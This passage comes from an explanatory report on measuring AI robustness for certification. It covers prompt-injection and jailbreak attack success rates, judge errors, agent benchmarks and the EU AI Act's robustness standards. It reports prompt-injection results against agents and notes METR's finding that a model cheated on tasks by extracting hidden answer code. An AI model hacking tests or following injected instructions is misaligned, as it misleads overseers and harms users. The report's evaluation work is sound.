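| Formal | 92% | 84% |
| Short | 91% | 83% |
| Chatty | 90% | 82% |
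| With typos | 89% | 82% |
| In very simple English | 63% | 81% |

Assistant A has the higher average, 85% to 82.4%, but on its worst version it gets only 63% right, compared with 81% for B. The spread between the best and worst versions is 29 points for A and 3 for B. Someone who writes very simple English probably always does, so the worst version matters more here than the average. The hospital should therefore probably buy B. Spread alone is a poor guide, because an assistant that always answers "ask your doctor" has a spread of 0.

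A stricter metric counts a question only if the assistant answers all five versions correctly. Random sampling can make this metric misleading. If an assistant has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, however the patient words it, it will get all five versions right only about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). The tester can check whether a low score comes from sampling or from wording by also asking the original version five times.

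The tester should choose all the versions before seeing any results, preferably using real patients' messages, and have someone check that the versions mean the same thing. Wording may affect more than accuracy. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, believes that the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats in a test.

### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

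The usual metric for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or attack goals that succeed under a stated protocol. A goal might be to make the assistant send a patient's record to a stranger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published figures are a share of goals, although the name suggests a share of attacks. The difference matters because a tester can make one attempt at each goal or a thousand.

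Suppose two assistants each have an attack success rate of 2% when the tester tries each of 100 goals once. With assistant C, every goal has a 2% chance of success at every attempt. With assistant D, two of the goals always succeed and the other 98 never do. If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt at goal $i$ succeeds, and attempts are independent, the share of the $n$ goals that an attacker can expect to achieve within $K$ attempts is

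$$ASR_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^K\right)$$

For assistant C, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. For assistant D, it is still 2%. These are the two extremes, so a reported 2% success rate for single attempts is compatible with anything from a 2% to an 87% chance of success within 100 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often.

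The two assistants also need different repairs. Blocking a sender after five failed attempts would limit the attacker to about 10% of the goals with assistant C, but it would not help with assistant D. Assistant D's provider has to find and fix the two weak spots.

Measured systems fall between the extremes. One common test uses prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every goal had been equally easy and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some goals were therefore probably very hard to achieve,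 even with many attempts.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts. Attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time at the first attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two 15-attempt rates are comparable because they come from the same test. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 would mix different numbers of attempts and possibly different attacks.

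The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all the situations the model might meet, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite, so a buyer can't estimate one rate from the other.

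Another way to account for repeated attempts is to measure how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the price of a method that reliably makes a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two of the four models, the testers found a method for under $300, and for the other two they found none below an estimated $14,000. This metric is easy to interpret, but like any attack test it depends on the testers' skill, so a better attacker might pay less.

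### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker can do.

Their main example of a failed comparison involves Llama 2, an older language model. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests and a rival method for 31%. But they collected one reply per request for the rival and 392 for their own method, which they counted as successful if the most promising of the 392 replies succeeded. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed.

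Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment under 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Success at a single attempt stayed near 20% in most settings, while success within 49 attempts varied widely. The settings hardly changed the average chance of success but changed how the chances were distributed over the requests, as with assistants C and D. In another test, they sent each request up to 50 times with no attack and succeeded with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in a study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. An attack method that needs many attempts should therefore have to beat simply repeating the request.

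A poor choice of requests can make an attack success rate meaningless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' rules, and reported very high success rates for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that fulfilling them would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The test counted answers to the harmless requests as successful attacks, even though a model should answer such requests.

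### Errors of automated judges

Even with well-chosen goals, the measured rate depends on the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $h$ the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

$$h\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge's measured rates are still 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it makes different kinds of error on them. These rates would result, for instance, from $h=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on the first system and $h=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ on the second. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate therefore doesn't show that the comparison is fair.

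False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ will produce a measured rate of about 5.9%, and most of the successes it counts will be false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently, and a single flag counts as a success. With 100 attempts per goal, the measured success rate will be about 87%, even if the system never fails. Human reviewers should therefore check the flagged replies whenever a test allows many attempts.

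A different judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two older Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

If a tester knows both error rates for a system, they can correct the measured rate $m$ by solving the formula for $\alpha$:

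$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

This requires human labels for replies from that particular system and to that kind of attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely collect.

### AILuminate and the resilience gap

The most thorough attempt to standardise such tests comes from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. Its jailbreak benchmark uses prompts written to get answers a model would normally refuse to give. MLCommons (2026) argued that ad hoc jailbreak tests are hard to defend and published a classification of attacks so testers can state which types they covered.

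*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models whose parameters are public. Each model received 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first as written and then in versions altered by known attacks. The benchmark's metric, the resilience gap, is the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack. On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

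| Type of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gap is useful because two models with equally good safety scores can differ greatly under attack. But a model that was already unsafe can also have a small gap, so a reader needs the rates both with and without an attack. The rates without an attack also come from small samples. With 24 requests and eight models, there were 192 replies per type of harm, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three flagged replies.

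Three large models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or replied in a form that the judge couldn't read. Only the first explanation would indicate robustness. The team therefore recommends reading such scores together with a model's general ability.

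Compared with human labels, the judge, a group of language models, missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those two rates can't both hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of replies even if every reply was safe, and this one flagged 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge or came from a different mix of models. They included 859 replies to only 15 requests, and all but 40 had a label from only one person.

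Maple and colleagues say that the unsafe rates are not precise estimates, but that the judge was stable enough to grade models relative to a reference model. They expect this comparison to remove part of the error that the models share. If the judge has the same error rates on every model, the order of the models is preserved, but the differences between them are still distorted. With $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, true rates of 5% and 25% become measured rates of 14% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 2.

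The average gap in version 0.5 of the benchmark was 19.8 points. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that models became safer. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average gap was still about 21 points.

### Agents and injected instructions

When the hospital's assistant reads email and books appointments, it acts as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks. An agent that ignores every email can't follow an attacker's instructions, but it can't do its job either. Benchmarks for agents therefore report resistance to attacks together with task success. *RAISED* (2026), which evaluates a way of training agents to resist injection, uses three common metrics:

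- Clean utility is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by booking the right appointment but also forwarding a patient's record. If utility under attack is 70% and the attack success rate is 20%, the share of cases in which the agent completes only the user's task could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Testers who have the individual results should report that share too, because it is what a hospital using the agent wants to know.

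*AutoDojo* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in less than 10% of cases. Adding a defence called PIGuard lowered this to 0.0%, but clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks tailored to the defence, 8.2% succeeded. Reporting only the 0.0% would make the agent look secure, even though it had lost more than a third of its clean utility and was still open to attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that defences can lower attack success by refusing too broadly, which creates a false sense of security.

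The overall attack success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. AutoDojo's attacks on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% of those where the user specified everything. A tester could get any rate in between by changing only the proportions of these tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, recommends analysing results for each task in addition to the overall rate. It also recommends testing repeated attempts, which in its experiments raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases.

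Agent tests need a baseline without an attack too, because an agent may by chance do what the attacker wants. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a task in which a model reviews a research paper. Even with no injected instructions, the result matched the attacker's goal in 3% of cases, so an attack success rate of 3% on that task would not be evidence that the attack works.

The same model can also get very different results in different environments. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A hospital whose assistant clicks through web pages would learn little from the coding result.

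### How the test set-up moves a score

Two results from 2026 show how much a test's set-up can change a score. Both measure capability rather than robustness, but robustness tests of agents involve the same set-up choices.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The amount of reasoning the testers allowed mattered mainly in the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Scores in the other harness never fell below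 96.7%.

ARC Prize uses the standard-harness score to compare models from different companies, and the other score to measure how well a model does with its own provider's features. Both are reasonable, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a standard-harness score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. For a certificate, the best set-up is the one the provider sells, with its filters and tools, because that is what the buyer will use.

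The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
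| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A test of the hospital's assistant would need similar rules for runs in which a tool crashes or the judge can't interpret a reply. Maple and colleagues, for example, excluded one of their twelve attacks from their results because of a limitation in their judge.

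### What a tester has to report

Current reports differ so much that buyers often can't compare them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in four kinds of environment and gave results for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one kind of environment, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

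Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a test measures, checking that the goals are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. These recommendations and the results from agent tests suggest a report like the following, with invented entries for the hospital's assistant.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System tested | Version 4, with its usual filters, email and calendar access, and randomness setting |
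| Goals | 200, chosen before the test from past incidents and a list by hospital staff |
| Attacker | Can send emails, can't see the model's internals, adapts after each failure |
| Attempts | Up to 100 per goal, with one success enough |
| Judge | A language model that missed 8% of successes in a sample with human labels; people check every reply it flags |
| Attack success | 2 goals at the first attempt, 6 within 10 attempts, 12 within 100 |
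| Same goals without an attack | 0 of 200 |
| Tasks completed | 88% without an attack, 84% under attack |
| Rewording | 86% correct on average over five versions of each question, 81% on the worst version |
| Unusable runs | 4, counted as successful attacks |

The raw counts let readers work out the uncertainty. Twelve successes in 200 goals is 6%, but if the goals are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%.

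None of these entries requires the provider to publish the attacks. Maple and colleagues keep their exact prompts and the judge's configuration secret, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. They make the full records available to authorised auditors, who can check whether the goals were harmful and the judge's decisions correct, but a buyer who sees only the published table can't check either.

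## What certification rules say about the choice of metric

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of some AI systems to make them robust and to assess them formally before selling them. The Act doesn't specify a robustness metric, so a company that sells credit-scoring models to banks, for example, makes nearly every decision about metrics itself.

The robustness requirements cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except for filters that detect financial fraud. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses too little risk for the strict rules, but Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, shows that this exception never covers systems that profile people. A credit score is a profile of someone's finances, so the company has to meet the requirements.

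### Choosing the metric

The central provision is Article 15 of the EU AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). It requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't define robustness or specify what level is appropriate. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

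A provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. If an applicant's income is missing, for instance, the credit model could pass the case to a bank employee instead of guessing. This would make the product more robust without changing the model, so a metric that tests only the model wouldn't measure the improvement.

Article 15 covers deliberate attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, which lists adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Resistance to adversarial examples therefore counts as cybersecurity under the Article, although machine-learning researchers would call it robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to bridge this gap between legal and technical terms. The division leaves some cases unclear. For example, an applicant who moves money between accounts to look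 better off is not obviously an "unauthorised third party" who exploits a vulnerability, but the wrong score does the bank the same harm either way.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't oblige providers to use them.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider to test the model before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the model's intended purpose. Running the final tests first and then picking the metric with the best result would break this rule. But the provider decides which metrics suit the purpose, and the Act doesn't explain what a probabilistic threshold is.

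Suppose the company requires the model to identify at least 70% of the borrowers who later default, when tested on loans from a recession year. In a test with 400 defaults, the model identifies 292, or 73%. The wording of Article 9 fits two readings of the threshold. The model passes if the threshold applies to the measured share, but fails if the company has to be 95% confident that the true share is at least 70%, because the lower confidence bound for 292 out of 400 is only about 69%.

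### What buyers and authorities get to see

The Act requires providers to tell their customers more about accuracy metrics than about robustness metrics. Article 15 requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, but it has no matching sentence for robustness.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity". The company must therefore state a level of robustness, but "including its metrics" most naturally refers only to accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the level, which for a credit model would include a recession.

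A figure on its own would be as unclear as the 90% advertised for the X-ray classifier. A robustness of 96% could mean that 96% of the model's decisions stay the same when applicants round their incomes, or that the model keeps 96% of its usual accuracy in a recession.

A bank could argue that such a figure violates Article 13 anyway, because the article requires complete and clear instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page supports this argument, since it recommends declaring the expected level of "performance metrics" in general. But recitals explain a law and don't create duties by themselves, so a provider could defend the narrower reading.

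Authorities can see much more, because the provider must keep the technical documentation set out in Annex IV for ten years and show it to them on request. This file must contain the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the main characteristics of the test data, and signed test reports. It must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for companies, mentions the accuracy metrics but omits the robustness metrics when it summarises the annex.

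The company therefore has to record and justify its robustness metric, but the Act doesn't require it to give this documentation to the bank. A bank that wants to know the metric should ask for it in the contract.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to approve the metric before the first sale, although national authorities can examine the documentation later and order corrections.

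Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are an exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, if the Commission has issued them, its "common specifications". Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such assessments. Until a harmonised standard or common specification for robustness exists, these providers can't assess themselves.

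The chest X-ray classifier from the earlier examples follows a third route. Medical-device law already requires a notified body to assess software of this kind, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The notified body can look at the test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The provider still proposes the metric, but has to convince the notified body, which has no stake in selling the product.

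None of these duties applies yet. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the original dates as August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside assessment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The credit-scoring company has to comply by the first of the new dates and the maker of the X-ray classifier by the second.

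### The standards on robustness

EU product laws often state general requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but it gives a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that followed a harmonised standard on robustness would no longer have to prove that its level of robustness is appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why.

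The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards. Under the current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the standards must require providers to select and declare accuracy metrics, measure them reliably, and take account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics for particular kinds of system. The request defines accuracy broadly, as the ability to perform the intended task, so a provider could declare recall or the expected cost of errors as its accuracy metric.

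The request's two-sentence section on robustness doesn't mention metrics. It requires the standards to cover everything in the fourth paragraph of Article 15, which deals with errors, faults and systems that keep learning after sale. The general part of the request also applies to robustness, and requires testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it must include "a range of technical solutions and options" from which the provider can choose. A standard could therefore meet the request and still leave the choice of robustness metric to the provider.

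The request requires each standard to include an annex showing which parts of the law it covers. The Act treats attacks separately from errors and faults, so a provider that follows a standard covering only errors and faults gets no presumption of conformity for resistance to attacks.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | European technical report since December 2023 |
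| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Mathematical proofs of robustness for neural networks | International standard, not adopted in Europe as of late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness for neural networks | International draft, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Public enquiry, March to May 2026 |
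| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted to public enquiry in May 2026 |

None of these documents currently gives a presumption of conformity for robustness. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and drafts have no legal effect.

CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) lists the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series as a technical report that provides background on existing methods, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. JRC points out that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report divides the methods into statistical tests, mathematical proofs, and experiments combined with expert judgement. It also lists performance measures such as recall and the AUROC. A provider can cite the report whichever of these it chooses.

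The second part covers how to select and apply methods for proving robustness. Tamponi and colleagues expected the third part to cover attacks and distribution shift, but its title in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026) is "Methodology for the use of statistical methods". Its subject is therefore the method of testing, though attacks or shifts could still appear as examples. All three parts apply only to neural networks, so the series offers little direct help if the credit-scoring company uses decision trees.

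### Where robustness sits in prEN 18229

The European standard on robustness has moved within a larger project, the AI trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229). Until recently, Part 2 was to cover both accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, still lists that scope for a version whose comment period closed in January 2026. That version was to provide "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains and uses.

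Part 2 now appears to be about transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists it under that title. The *AI trustworthiness framework* record from DIN, the German standards institute, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes requirements for transparency. Anyone who orders the draft because of that title may get a document on the wrong subject.

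Accuracy and robustness became separate projects on 4 August 2026, and DIN now lists them as Part 4 and Part 5. The entry for Part 5 names the responsible working group but lists no draft for purchase or comment, so there is no public draft of Part 5 that prescribes a metric, a perturbation or a threshold. The abstract of Part 4 on StandICT.eu describes requirements and guidance for accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". If Part 5 follows the same plan, it will probably contain rules for choosing a metric and leave the choice to providers.

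Part 5 may not be ready in time. The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025 and expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after work on Part 5 began. DIN lists September 2025 as the start of Part 2 and January 2027, 16 months later, as the date of its draft edition. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, the month the credit-scoring company has to comply. The working group may be faster because it can reuse text from the old Part 2. But it has had trouble finding people. StandICT.eu's undated notice *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* says the group was "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

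A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided, as an exceptional measure to speed up their AI standards, to skip the vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If Part 5 goes through the same procedure, a critic who finds its rules on metrics too loose might have to wait for the second edition.

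The Commission can object earlier, because it will check all the standards it requested before they go to public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Tamponi and colleagues report that the checklist requires the mandatory parts of a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that only told providers to choose a suitable metric should therefore fail this check, while one that told them how to choose and what evidence to record would have a better chance of passing.

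### The Joint Research Centre's expectations

The JRC brief is the clearest public account of what a standard on robustness should contain, though it doesn't represent the Commission's official position. It calls for requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and, as far as possible, horizontal, meaning they apply to many types of AI system in many sectors.

JRC accepts that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It expects standards to give providers criteria for selecting robustness measures and to set the technical conditions for testing. Providers would then define their own metrics to suit the system's use and risks. For accuracy, JRC goes further and expects requirements that make the provider's metrics and thresholds "demonstrably appropriate".

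Tamponi and colleagues think a standard can hardly be both generic and suited to each context. That is true if the standard has to name the metrics, but less true if it prescribes the steps for choosing them. For example, a rule that every provider must test on data from a period after the training data ended would be specific enough for both a credit model and an X-ray classifier. But somebody would still have to decide how much decline is acceptable in each case, and JRC leaves that mostly open for robustness.

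### The Spanish guideline

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guideline on robustness that companies can use until harmonised standards exist. It grew out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies tried out the AI Act's requirements under supervision. The December 2025 edition names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard for robustness, but that reference is now out of date.

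The guideline divides the assessment into six steps. The provider sets its robustness goals and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. An annex lists possible metrics, but the provider must select the one that best fits the intended purpose and the risks.

In one example, a company sells software that helps an employer decide whom to promote, and the company itself decides how to test it. Its design team chooses four properties to test, including stability and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and sets a threshold for each. It records every experiment together with the version of the model, then analyses the results with the AUROC and with lift, which measures how much better the model's top choices are than random ones.

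The other example concerns software that flags false reports to the authorities. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random, and checks whether the classifications change. This specifies the perturbation, the budget and the search method, which is more than most rules do. However, the example sets no limit on how many classifications may change. Random replacement also misses most of the changes an attacker would find, and it can alter a report's meaning.

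Under the guideline, a provider whose system isn't robust enough returns to whichever step needs correcting. The provider may add goals or metrics, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeats the process until it reaches its goal. Such changes are normal in development, when early tests are often badly designed. In a final assessment, adopting a new metric would conflict with Article 9 unless the provider set it before testing again.

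AESIA also recommends verifying both local and global robustness. Local robustness concerns inputs near one example, such as a picture of a car rotated by five degrees. Global robustness is a guarantee for every input within a defined range. For credit decisions, such a guarantee could require that rounding an applicant's income never changes the score by more than a stated amount, which the company might be able to prove for a small set of decision trees. It can't require that rounding never changes the decision, for the same reason as with borderline X-rays.

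AESIA's guideline recommends that the provider give the deployer, in this case the bank, a dashboard with all the robustness metrics. The bank would then learn which metric the 96% refers to, which Article 13 of the Act doesn't clearly require. If the model falls below the levels the provider guaranteed and the provider can't restore them, AESIA recommends that it correct the documentation and notify the banks.

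### Rules for a defined use

Narrower documents can be more specific. CEN's draft on computer vision, *prEN 18281* (2026), defines methods for evaluating systems that interpret images, but it mainly covers the quality of their results rather than their robustness to changes. For biometrics, CEN's *Personal identification* (2026) combines tests on stored data with tests in simulated real situations. It also covers impostors, such as someone who holds up a photograph of another person's face. CEN intends this document as a basis for certification, but following it is voluntary.

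The AI Act leaves most technical requirements for aviation to aviation law. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in its *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. Under the guidance, a company first defines the AI component's operating domain, like the one described earlier for runway detection, then checks that the model is stable throughout that domain and tests its robustness in adverse conditions. EASA doesn't set one metric for all aircraft systems, but a company that excludes a difficult part of the domain also gives up the right to use the system there. EASA must accept the evidence before the aircraft can fly with the system.

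US medical-device law contains binding rules for particular types of software. One of them, section 892.2090 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease in medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such products before sale. The maker must measure how well the software performs on its own, separately from how well doctors perform with its help, and must use appropriate measures of diagnostic accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity. The regulation sets no minimum score.

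The rule is stricter about the test data, which must represent the patients who will use the software and include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases and images taken in different ways. The maker must be able to estimate performance for each group, with a confidence interval.

This would have exposed the weakness in the X-ray classifier that its maker advertised as 90% robust. If the intended use includes older scanners, the maker would have to report that the classifier found only 40 of 100 pneumonias on their images, and that its true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

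## How free choice of metric becomes a loophole

Most of these rules let the provider choose its robustness metric, or at least propose one. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier requires at least 88% correct labels under each of three changes. The classifier gets 93% with added noise and 92% with blur, but only 85% on X-rays altered to look like an older scanner's, so it fails. The maker can change the metric in an afternoon instead of spending months improving the classifier.

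### Selection and honest tailoring

Selective metric choice means choosing or adjusting a metric because the system passes on it, rather than because it fits the system's use. A company can choose a metric selectively even if another company chose the same metric honestly.

The company would be tailoring the metric to the use if it dropped the older-scanner test in March, before any testing, because all its customers have new scanners. Dropping the test in June because of the 85% result would be selective. The June report could still contain the same tests, results and explanation as the March one, and the explanation could be true. The difference is whether the company would have dropped the test if the classifier had passed it.

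Timing is a clue to the motive but doesn't settle it. Developers often know from early trials what their system is bad at, so they can leave tests of those weaknesses out of a plan written before official testing starts. A late change can also be honest. If the program that imitates the older scanner turns out to cut off part of the lungs, the test is faulty, and the company can prove this to someone who hasn't seen the score.

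The harm from dropping a test depends on whether the company also narrows the classifier's intended use. If it drops the test on older scanners and tells hospitals not to use the classifier with those scanners, it is claiming less, and hospitals can act on that instruction. If it keeps selling to every hospital, those with older scanners lose the warning the test would have given them.

A company that defends its system with a flattering metric didn't necessarily choose the metric for that reason either. COMPAS is software that helps US courts judge how dangerous defendants are. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica said it was biased against black people because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were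 about equally likely to reoffend. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) explains that a program can't satisfy both criteria when one group reoffends more often overall. The paper calls the dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, its term for selective reporting of fairness results, but doesn't claim that either side did it on purpose.

Selection can also happen by accident. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that developers can game a metric unintentionally by overfitting to it, or tuning a model so closely to one measure that the good result doesn't carry over to anything else. An engineer who tries five metrics and then finds a good argument for the one that passed may sincerely believe the argument, but the hospital still gets the same unreliable classifier as it would from deliberate gaming.

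### Easier changes, smaller budgets and weaker searches

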